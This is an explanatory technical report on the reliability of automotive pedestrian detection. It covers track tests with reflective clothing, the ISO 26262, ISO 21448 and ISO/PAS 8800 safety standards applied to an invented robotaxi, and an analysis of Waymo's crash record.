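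The Accord is the best evidence that high-visibility clothing can make automatic braking less reliable at night. It braked for the ordinary dummy in three runs out of five, but in all five runs with the reflective dummy it gave no warning, did not brake and hit the dummy at full speed. The totals, 13 collisions avoided against 12, suggest that the clothing made hardly any difference overall.

Chance is unlikely to explain five failures in a set of five runs. The cars failed to brake at all in eight of the 40 night runs, or 20%. If every run had carried the same independent 20% risk, all five runs in a particular set would fail about once in 3,100 times (0.2⁵), and the chance of this happening in any of the eight sets of night runs would be about 1 in 400. The failures were concentrated in one car and one outfit, much as the misses in the deep-darkness example are concentrated in one kind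 of encounter. The Accord's detector may have produced too few usable detections for tracking, fusion and planning, which can bridge a gap between detections but need some to begin with. AAA recorded only warnings and braking, so the detector may instead have found the dummy and a later stage rejected it as a false alarm.

Some failures were delays. By day, the Accord started braking about 11 to 12 metres from the ordinary dummy. At night, when it responded at all, it started at 6 to 10 metres, and when it braked latest, it hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. That run would still count as a successful detection. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs, so it had evidently detected something in its path, but it never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only through regenerative braking, which starts when the driver releases the accelerator, and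 it hit the dummy twice at about 26 km/h.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found the same dependence on clothing in other cars. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), it tested three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h), varying a dummy's clothing and the road lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one trial. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, whatever the lighting.

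A test engineer would have been unlikely to predict some of the results. When the dummy wore white and there was no road lighting, the CR-V did not slow. With 10 lux of light on the crosswalk it slowed by 95% on average, but with 20 lux, the level that federal guidance recommends, it slowed by only 62%. The CR-V had also earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's ordinary night test, which was presumably accurate for the black shirts and blue trousers the dummies wear in that test.

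Crash records suggest that the problem extends beyond the test track. IIHS finds that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. This is the most direct evidence about whole vehicles, since it counts collisions with real people, but it comes from earlier research on older cars. Carmakers have since had a reason to improve, because the institute's higher safety award, which the 2026 CX-5 received, requires a good rating for pedestrian braking (IIHS, 2026). AAA wants regulators and standards bodies to add high-visibility clothing to their tests.

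Both track studies are small. They tested a few car models at one approach speed, with an adult dummy crossing at a right angle, and their percentages can't be applied directly to a robotaxi. An ADS usually has more sensors and computing power, and it can slow down before an emergency develops. But it has no driver to fall back on, so failing to detect a pedestrian because of their clothing would matter more.

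### How far a second kind of sensor helps

The usual remedy for a shared cause such as darkness is a sensor that works in a different way. How much it helps depends on how it performs in the cases the first sensor misses:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If all the camera's misses are due to darkness, the lidar should still miss only about 1% of those people, because it supplies its own light. Together, the two sensors would miss about 1 pedestrian in 10,000. But if the camera mostly misses small children half hidden by parked cars, the lidar may miss many of them too, because they return fewer laser points. If it misses half of them, the joint miss rate is about 1 in 200. Adding more sensors to the same car is unlikely to help when a van hides a child completely.

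Heavy rain and fog scatter both visible light and laser pulses, so they can weaken a camera and a lidar at the same time. They affect radar much less, but people reflect radio waves less strongly than cars do. The general argument for combining all three sensors is that each works in conditions where another is weak.

Different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to physics, such as a gap in the data used to train their networks. If the people who label the data leave out wheelchair users, the camera's network and the lidar's network will both learn to ignore them, so combining the two sensors gives little protection. Rare clothing, postures and vehicles cause the same problem.

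The developer has to decide what the car does when only one of its two sensors detects a pedestrian. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects one, it misses only the people whom both sensors miss, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both sensors detect one, most false alarms disappear, but the car misses anyone whom either sensor misses. If each sensor independently misses 1% of pedestrians, the car fails to brake for 0.01% of them under the first rule and about 2% (1 − 0.99²) under the second. Practical systems weigh the confidence of each sensor and fall somewhere between these rules, but they still have to trade missed pedestrians against false alarms.

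The track tests give reason not to judge a system by its number of sensors. Tesla's car relies on cameras alone and the Forester's system on a pair of cameras, yet both did better at night than the Hondas, which combine a camera with radar. This is not evidence that radar does harm, because the tests covered so few cars and their software differs in many other ways. None of the seven models had lidar, the sensor that should help most in the dark. Even a full set of sensors only improves the chance of detection and does not ensure that the car will stop. At Tempe, the radar and the lidar had both detected the woman in time to stop, but the car still hit her.

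## ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a pedestrian detector

A developer who wants to show that a car's pedestrian detection is safe can work with three main documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the risk from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the risk from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to learned components.

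This section uses the example of an imaginary driverless taxi that operates day and night in one city at up to 50 km/h. It has a camera and a lidar, each with its own neural network for detecting pedestrians. The developer has to show that the camera's network is safe enough. The taxi's figures are invented except where a source is named.

### Rating the hazard

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with the whole vehicle. They list the ways a function could malfunction, consider each malfunction in different driving situations, and rate each combination on three scales (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive). Exposure, the probability of being in that situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs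 from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). If no rating is zero, the result depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough to deal with malfunctions.

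Suppose the malfunction is that the vehicle doesn't brake for a pedestrian in its path. Plausible ratings for three vehicles are:

| Vehicle | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi on city streets | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Car with a supervising driver on the same streets | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Driverless vehicle on a motorway, where pedestrians are rare | S3 | E2 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |

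The ratings are judgements, and another team might choose differently. After Tempe, for instance, an engineer could reasonably argue for a controllability rating of C3 even with a supervising driver.

The level applies to a safety goal, here that the taxi must brake for pedestrians in its path, and the components that the goal depends on inherit it. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults but not for software. It instead recommends software development methods, with more methods and stronger recommendations at higher levels. ASIL D therefore governs how carefully the developer must build the detector's software, but it doesn't limit how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

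### The V-model and a network's weights

ISO 26262 arranges development as a V. Engineers work down the left side, breaking the safety goal into requirements for the system, then for its software, and then for each small unit of code. They work up the right side by testing the units, the assembled software and finally the vehicle, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

This works well for the taxi's brake controller, but for the detector the left side stops early. Engineers can require the network to report pedestrians in the taxi's path, but they can't break that requirement down into smaller ones for individual weights, because training sets all the weights together. As a result, three of the usual software checks lose most of their value.

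The first is code review. The program that runs a network is easy to review because it is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds. But whether the detector reports a man in a wheelchair depends on millions of weights that nobody wrote, and a reviewer can't tell a good weight from a bad one.

Requirement tracing also works poorly for a neural network. Each requirement should lead to the piece of software that fulfils it, and each piece of software should lead back to a requirement. A rule about brake pressure might lead to 30 lines of code, but "Report people in wheelchairs" leads to the entire network, as does every other requirement placed on it.

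Testers measure coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, because untested code may contain errors. In a typical neural network, processing a single photograph runs almost every line, so coverage is close to 100% after one test. This gives no assurance that the network will process the next photograph correctly.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how machine learning affects the standard, from hazard analysis to the phases of software development, and recommended changes in five areas. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki went through every requirement in Part 6, which covers software. They adapted each one for networks trained on labelled examples and proposed new ones where they found gaps, but described the understanding of safe machine learning as "still in its infancy". ISO has since done a similar analysis of the gaps in ISO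 26262 for machine learning, in an annex to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). In ISO's draft of August 2024, that annex covers Part 4, on whole systems, as well as Part 6.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The detector can satisfy ISO 26262 and still miss a pedestrian even when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 deals with such cases by sorting driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

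| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the taxi brakes | A pedestrian wears reflective strips at night, and tests show that the detector misses her |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested the scenario, but the taxi would cope | Nobody has tested the scenario, and the taxi would hit someone |

The developer's task is to shrink both hazardous groups. Hodge and colleagues describe how the standard's clauses divide this work. Engineers look for triggering conditions under clause 7, then reduce the risk and judge the remaining risk under clause 8. Clause 9 requires a plan for verification and validation. Clause 10 covers tests of known scenarios, and clause 11 covers the search for unknown ones.

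Reflective clothing is an example of how the known part works. The track tests of production cars give the taxi's engineers reason to suspect that such clothing is a triggering condition, so they move a dummy in reflective strips across a dark road and find that the detector misses it. They can add pedestrians in reflective clothing to the training data, rely more on the lidar at night or lower the taxi's speed after dark. If the taxi then stops reliably, the scenario has become known and safe.

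Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because the developer can't list them. Long drives on real roads reveal some. Hodge and colleagues propose a cheaper way to find more. One language model writes unusual scenarios from a description of the system, its requirements and its surroundings, and a second model criticises them. A simulator runs and scores the revised scenarios, and the method uses the scores to choose whether the next batch should vary the failures or try something new. Grouping the failures then helps identify the conditions that trigger them. In their simulations, this method found more hazards than the methods they compared it with. But a simulator contains only the effects its builders modelled, so a reflective strip that confuses a real camera may cause no trouble in simulation. The number of hazardous scenarios found also doesn't show how many remain.

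### How much risk may remain

ISO 21448 drops exposure from the criteria for deciding which hazards need a closer look. According to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, engineers must evaluate the residual risk of any hazard whose severity and controllability ratings are both above zero, however rare it is.

Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the software mistakenly places it on the motorway and offers hands-free steering, which the driver accepts. The hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so under ISO 26262 the feature is labelled QM and needs no special safety measures. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard requires an evaluation of its residual risk. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that developers should stop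 treating QM components that contain AI as harmless. Their argument is sound, although the example is only an illustration and they assume that the remaining risk is too high.

A developer can choose among several principles for deciding what is acceptable:

- The new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Engineers know this by its French initials, GAMAB.
- The benefits to safety must outweigh any new risks, which is called a positive risk balance.
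- The developer must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than the safety it buys. This is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".
- The new technology must add very little to the rate at which people die anyway. This is MEM, minimum endogenous mortality.

The choice of principle can determine whether a taxi passes. Suppose it hits half as many adults as human drivers do but slightly more children. It would satisfy the first two principles if the developer applied them to pedestrians as a whole. Under ALARP it would fail if a reasonably practicable improvement for children existed, such as driving more slowly near schools. The standard doesn't specify which principle to use, but the developer has to turn the chosen one into a validation target, a number it can check by testing.

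### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

"PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is 172 pages long, according to ISO, and applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Engineers use the older standards to analyze hazards and assign safety requirements, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 when a requirement is assigned to a learned component.

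ISO/PAS 8800 mainly adds a way of reasoning about output insufficiencies, which are outputs that fall short of what safety requires even though the hardware and code are working. Examples include a missing pedestrian, a box two metres out of place or a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist. The specification traces these outputs back to their causes. If the training data contain no wheelchair users, the network may have a weakness that nobody notices until a triggering condition occurs, in this case a wheelchair user crossing the road. The network then leaves her off the object list and the taxi doesn't brake. The developer can act at each point by changing the data, the network, the sensors around it or where the taxi drives.

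Applied to the taxi, the three documents divide the work roughly as follows.

| What goes wrong | Where the requirements come from |
|---|---|
| A hardware fault corrupts a number in the chip that runs the network | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error distorts images before they reach the network | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun washes out the camera's image | ISO 21448 |
| The network misses wheelchair users because its training data contain none | ISO/PAS 8800, as an extension of ISO 21448 |
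| The developer installs the wrong version of the network's weights | ISO/PAS 8800, as an adaptation of ISO 26262 |

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) draws the same boundary between the standards. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the vehicle function as a whole and any conventional code around the model stay under ISO 26262. If the model can't meet a requirement, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can add a sensor or restrict the ODD.

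### From a vehicle target to a miss rate

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the specification for a stop-sign detector. Hawkins, a lecturer at the University of York, wrote the guide for BSI, the British standards body. Engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They work out the acceptable probability of missing each sign from the number the car will pass. They then consider how many detections the car needs per sign, and at what distance, to stop comfortably. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

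Hawkins doesn't say how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, so nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. Trying out figures for the taxi shows how much the answer depends on them.

Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a target. Suppose the taxi's developer adopts it for the whole vehicle and allots a tenth of it to cases in which neither sensor's network reports a pedestrian in the taxi's path. The rest has to cover wrong predictions, late braking, collisions with other cars and so on. Suppose also that once every 100 km the taxi meets a pedestrian whom it would hit if it didn't react. Call this an encounter. The acceptable rate at which both networks miss is then

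10⁻⁷ per km ÷ 10⁻² encounters per km = 10⁻⁵ per encounter,

or 1 pedestrian in 100,000. If the lidar's network misses only 1 in 100 of the people whom the camera's network has missed, the camera's network may miss

10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻³,

or 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The three-over-n formula gives the amount of testing, without a single failure, that would support each figure with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Limit | Failure-free testing needed |
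|---|---|---|
| Undesired events of every kind | 1 per million km | 3 million km |
| Pedestrians whom both networks miss, by distance | 1 per 10 million km | 30 million km |
| Pedestrians whom both networks miss, by encounter | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 encounters |
| Pedestrians whom the camera's network misses | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters |
| Of those, pedestrians whom the lidar's network also misses | 1 in 100 | 300 camera misses |

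Testing the camera's network is practical, but a network that only just met the limit would usually fail the test. The developer needs a considerably better network or a longer test. For example, a test that allows three misses requires about 7,750 encounters.

The lidar's 1 in 100 is the weakest link in the chain. To confirm that figure, testers need the lidar's network to detect all of 300 pedestrians whom the camera's network missed. If the camera's network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the two networks together takes just as many, so splitting the target between them saves no testing. Engineers could produce camera misses faster by choosing dark streets or dazzling the lens, but the lidar's results there would be weak evidence about conditions that nobody has thought of.

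If the two networks were trained on data with the same gaps, the lidar network might miss half of the people the camera network misses. Together they would then miss 1 pedestrian in 2,000, or five per million kilometres. That is 50 times the allotment and five times the target for the entire vehicle, yet the camera network's own test results would not change.

### From encounters to frames

The developer also has to turn the limit per encounter into a measure the detector can be scored on. Suppose the tracker confirms a pedestrian once the detector has found her in three out of six consecutive frames. With Hawkins's figure of 95% of frames and independent misses, the detector would find her in fewer than three frames about once in 12,000 encounters, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the misses all fell in the same 5% of encounters, it would miss 1 pedestrian in 20, so the developer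 has to limit long gaps in detection as well as the share of frames missed.

Then there is the distance. The formula that Feifel and colleagues used gives a stopping distance of 44.3 metres at 50 km/h on a slippery road. Six frames at ten frames a second add 8.3 metres, so the detector must start finding pedestrians at about 53 metres. A 1.1-metre child at that distance is as small in the image as a 1.75-metre adult 84 metres away. The finished requirement might read:

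*Within the ODD, the detector shall find at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians who are in the taxi's path or about to enter it, in three of six consecutive frames, before the taxi is within 44.3 metres of them.*

The requirement leaves out people who step out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, whom the taxi can protect only by driving slowly past the van. It also needs a second one to limit false alarms, which is easy to set too loosely. Hawkins's version appears to require that at least 99% of frames without a stop sign produce no false detection. At ten frames a second, that would allow a false stop sign every ten seconds.

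Hawkins next converts the requirements into one score that data scientists can use during training. This score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and combines misses, false alarms and the position of the boxes. The stop-sign detector has to reach 0.90. However, detectors with quite different mixtures of errors can reach the same score. Hawkins accepts that the developer must justify the threshold against each of the original requirements. For pedestrians, it would be safer to keep a separate limit on misses.

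### The input space and the data

A miss rate means little without the conditions in which it holds. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to define the input space, which is everything the learned component may receive. Hawkins divides this into two parts. The semantic part describes the world in front of the camera, such as streets, weather, light and people, and follows from the ODD. The syntactic part describes the data, such as image size and resolution. Ordinary code can check some of this before an image reaches the network. If an image is too dark or noisy, or the camera is damaged, the code can reject the image, and the taxi can slow down or stop.

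The specification then extends the safety work to the dataset. The developer must plan how to gather, label, check and maintain the data, analyse how gaps in the data could cause a dangerous error, and link each data requirement to a safety requirement on the network. These links partly replace tracing safety requirements to the network's weights, which isn't possible. For example, engineers can trace a requirement to detect wheelchair users to the images the network learned from, even though they can't identify which part of the network detects them.

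Hawkins sorts the requirements on data under four headings. For the taxi they might look like this:

| Heading | Requirement on the taxi's data |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The images come from the taxi's model of camera, at the height where the taxi carries it, on streets like those of its city |
| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole person, including any part behind a parked car, and people in wheelchairs count as pedestrians |
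| Balance | There are enough children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles for the network to learn from |
| Completeness | The images cover every feasible combination of weather, light, clothing and concealment |

Completeness is the most demanding. Hawkins lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of concealment and three of damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of which can't occur. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. One image of each kind of sign in each combination would take 74,304 images, so the dataset probably can't cover them all. Hawkins found a shortage of images with heavy rain and filled it with synthetic ones. For pedestrians the list would be much longer, because they also vary in clothing and posture.

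The example also shows the compromises that real projects make. The car was for British roads, but the images came from German roads and from a different camera of comparable performance. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use. A safety assessor would have to decide whether that was enough.

People who did not develop the detector should assemble the final test set, and Hawkins advises against balancing it as one would the training data. He adds extra images at the limits of the permitted conditions, along with combinations that people find difficult, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. These images don't form the representative sample that the three-over-n calculation requires, so the taxi's developer needs two test sets, a hard one for finding failures and a representative one for estimating how often they occur.

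Even the representative set gives only an average miss rate. The developer needs 3,000 encounters with children in rain at night to show that the detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of them.

### Architectural measures and run-time monitors

If testing can't establish that the network is reliable enough, the developer can design the taxi to rely on it less. One established design pairs a complex component with a simple monitor that can overrule it. The complex component performs better in normal use, but most of the safety requirements are assigned to the monitor because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

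Skoglund and colleagues applied this design to an electric car's battery. A neural network estimates how much charge is left, and an error could lead to overcharging and, at worst, a fire. A conventional monitor measures voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery reaches a dangerous state. They warn that the monitor must be able to intervene in every kind of failure. Otherwise some safety requirements still apply to the network, and the developer has to verify it under ISO/PAS 8800.

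No simple instrument like a thermometer can show whether a pedestrian detector has missed someone. A monitor can detect the miss only if it can detect people independently, which also requires perception. The closest substitute is probably a simple program that brakes for any solid object the lidar finds in the taxi's path. It needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it will also brake for plastic bags and spray.

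Aslam and colleagues' monitor compares the object lists from a car's camera and lidar. It uses the car's speed and steering to calculate a zone around and ahead of the car, and ignores objects outside that zone. Inside it, the two lists must agree within limits that come from a hazard analysis. A persistent disagreement can trigger a fallback, such as an emergency stop. So far they have tested the monitor only on a model car in a laboratory. It would not further reduce misses in the taxi's calculation, because the lidar's 1 in 100 already accounts for everyone the lidar detects and the camera misses. The monitor is useful because it records disagreements and can stop a taxi whose sensors have begun to diverge.

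The design also has a place for a second monitor, which checks whether the current situation resembles those the developers prepared for. This monitor could detect a snowstorm in a city where it normally doesn't snow. It is less likely to help when the network misses a child in an ordinary-looking scene.

### The assurance argument

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to assemble all this into an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that covers the learned component. The developer starts with a claim, such as that the detector meets its safety requirements throughout the ODD, and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence.

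The best-known method for building such an argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It predates ISO/PAS 8800 and has six stages, each of which produces both evidence and a piece of the argument. For the taxi they would be:

1. Define the detector's role in the taxi, its surroundings and the safety requirements that it inherits.
2. Turn these into requirements that a test can measure, such as the limit of 1 miss in 1,000.
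3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the network, and record why the developers chose this design and this version.
5. Verify it on data that its developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the taxi, and check that it still meets its requirements alongside the real camera, tracker and brakes.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* followed AMLAS to produce a complete safety argument for a pedestrian detector, but the detector ran in a simulator under a narrow set of conditions. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the evidence AMLAS requires takes a lot of work to produce and that most of the process is manual. They add that the method concentrates on development and offers less for systems that keep learning or adapting after release.

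Developers can also trust their own safety argument too readily when it is tidy. Chen and colleagues build on the Assurance 2.0 approach, which requires developers to record defeaters, the reasons why a claim might be false. The developer claims that the lidar's network misses only 1 in 100 of the people whom the camera's network misses. An obvious defeater is that the same company labelled the training data for both networks. The developer must then refute this defeater with evidence or openly accept the remaining risk.

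Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the British developer Wayve, wrote their framework for end-to-end driving systems, which may not produce a list of objects. Without that list, the requirement to find 999 pedestrians in 1,000 can't be applied. The developer can still set a target for the taxi as a whole, but can't divide it among sensors and stages, and has to test nearly all of it by driving, on the road or in simulation. The framework organises the claims and evidence across requirements, testing and the period after release, but it doesn't reduce the 30 million kilometres.

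### After release

Only a large fleet can cover such distances. If 1,000 taxis each drive 200 km a day, they reach 30 million kilometres in 150 days. By then the taxis are carrying passengers, so field data can show whether the fleet meets the target only after it has entered service.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats assurance as continuing work. The developer has to collect data from the road, look for new risks and review the argument periodically. But a taxi doesn't record a pedestrian it never detected, so the developer has to look for indirect signs, such as a disagreement between the sensors, or a person who first appears on the object list at 15 metres although she was in plain view at 50. Complaints and collisions are also evidence, but they come late.

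Developers usually fix a weakness by retraining the network, but Abbaspour and colleagues point out that the specification requires a new approval before a modified AI system goes back on the road. This approval is the developer's own release decision, separate from any legal approval. Strictly, the count of failure-free kilometres also restarts from zero, so a developer with 1,000 taxis who retrains the network every month will never accumulate 30 million kilometres on one version. In practice, the developer replays recordings of earlier encounters through the new network and argues that it is at least as good as the old one. This is reasonable as long as the recordings include the kinds of people the new network might detect less well.

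### The missing thresholds

The main criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 is that it does not specify figures such as the 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence that the taxi's developer chose. Hodge and colleagues write that it defines what developers must achieve but not how they should verify and quantify it. They have some interest in drawing attention to this gap because they are proposing a tool to fill part of it, but the published examples support their criticism.

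For example, Abbaspour and colleagues derive a requirement that the software for their motorway feature judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a suitable road. The same requirement allows no more than one false judgement in ten hours. The software must produce a confidence score at least five times a second. At that minimum rate, it makes 180,000 judgements in ten hours, so the 99% target allows 1,800 errors, but the other limit allows only one. The two limits could be reconciled if a run of errors counted as one, but the paper has no such rule. It presents the figures as a proof of concept, and the specification prescribes no method that would have exposed the conflict.

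ISO argues in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and the technology is changing too fast, for one document to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to make its own safety argument.

The reply is convincing on thresholds, because a single limit for all pedestrian detectors would be too strict for some vehicles and dangerously lax for others. If the taxi met a pedestrian in its path once every 10 km instead of every 100, its camera network could miss only 1 in 10,000. If the lidar's network missed half of the people the camera's network missed, the limit for the camera network would be 1 in 50,000, even at the original rate of encounters.

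The reply is weaker on methods. A standard could leave the numbers open and still require every developer to state the target for the vehicle, the assumed rate of encounters, the assumed overlap between the sensors' misses and the confidence level of each test. An assessor could then see that the taxi's case depends on an unproven figure of 1 in 100. Other documents offer some guidance of this kind. The 2025 specification ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, includes an example of validation by calculating collision rates, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases, offers another framework for arguing that a vehicle is safe.

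The applications from 2025 and 2026 cover a stop-sign detector, a battery estimator, an end-to-end driving system, a motorway feature and a generator of test scenarios. They show that engineers can follow the specification's steps. None reports the approval of a pedestrian detector in a production vehicle, so there is little public evidence of how strictly assessors apply the specification.

ISO is preparing a full international standard to replace ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and in March it abandoned a plan for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October it registered two projects for the new standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the terms and concepts, and Part 2 will contain general requirements for every kind of AI, which later parts can refine for machine learning and for particular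 uses.

The same ISO committee may publish the methods separately. In June 2026 it began two technical reports, which the German standards body lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The first addresses the gap that Hodge and colleagues describe. But ISO's technical reports provide information without setting requirements, so developers will be free to ignore both.

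## Waymo's crash record and its school bus recall

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. Its fleet has driven far enough for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers, and the results favor Waymo. But in the autumn of 2025 its cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children, and some kept doing so after an update meant to prevent it.

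### How far a fleet must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles. By the three-over-n formula (strictly, 2.996 over n), a fleet with no deaths at all would need

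2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile) ≈ 275 million miles

to establish a lower rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

A lower human death rate is harder to beat, so the distance increases as that rate falls. NHTSA's 2024 estimate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles gives a distance of 250 million miles, and its estimate of 1.06 for the first half of 2025 gives 283 million.

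Waymo has probably driven that far. Its system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's first school bus investigation. The notice put the fleet at roughly 2,000 cars. By November 2026 it had grown to 4,488 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). If each car kept up the same weekly mileage, the total is now roughly 300 million miles.

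But that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck the rider. Neither death looks like Waymo's fault, but the national rate includes all deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, which more than doubles the distance needed, to 594 million miles at the 2025 rate. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, because the national rate spreads each death over the mileage of all the vehicles involved.

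Measuring a fatality rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a fleet must record about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Researchers therefore compare more frequent events, such as crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

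### The comparison over 56.7 million miles

The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025) by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who worked for Waymo. It covers driving with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025.

The researchers calculated Waymo's crash rate by counting its cars in federally required crash reports and dividing by the mileage the company publishes. They based the human crash rate on police records and official estimates of mileage.

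To make the two comparable, the researchers limited the human figures to passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road and in the same places as Waymo's cars. Location matters because robotaxis spend much of their time in dense city centres, where people crash more often per mile than across a whole county. The researchers also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these are never reported to the police. They counted crashes regardless of fault, so a crash counts against Waymo even if another driver hits its car from behind at a red light.

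| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes between vehicles at junctions, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at junctions, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |

The largest part of the improvement came at junctions. Injury crashes were 92% less frequent for pedestrians and 82% less frequent for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Of the 11 crash types studied, six had a statistically significant drop in injury crashes, and the other five had no significant difference in either direction.

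Waymo's updated count reached 127 million miles at the end of September 2025. A year later, according to Rivers, the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo's employees wrote the study, and Waymo supplied the mileage. An outsider can check the crash reports but has to trust the company on how far its cars have driven. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024) provides a partial check by using liability insurance claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than people driving recent cars. Waymo's staff helped to write that study too, with researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re, but Swiss Re supplied the human benchmark, and insurers lose money if they misjudge claims.

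The choice of benchmark is more debatable. Adding unreported crashes raises the human crash rate, which makes Waymo look slightly better. An 80% reduction against the adjusted rate would be a 71% reduction against police records alone (1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.68).

The average human driver is also a weak benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Waymo can reply that its cars share the road with these drivers and often replace them. The choice of benchmark matters more for serious injuries than for injuries overall. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's 80% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 60% when compared with them, which is still large. But the low end of the interval for serious injuries, a 39% reduction, would become a 22% increase. The data from 56.7 million miles support the claim that Waymo's cars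 injure fewer people than average drivers do, but don't settle whether the cars cause fewer serious injuries than careful drivers do.

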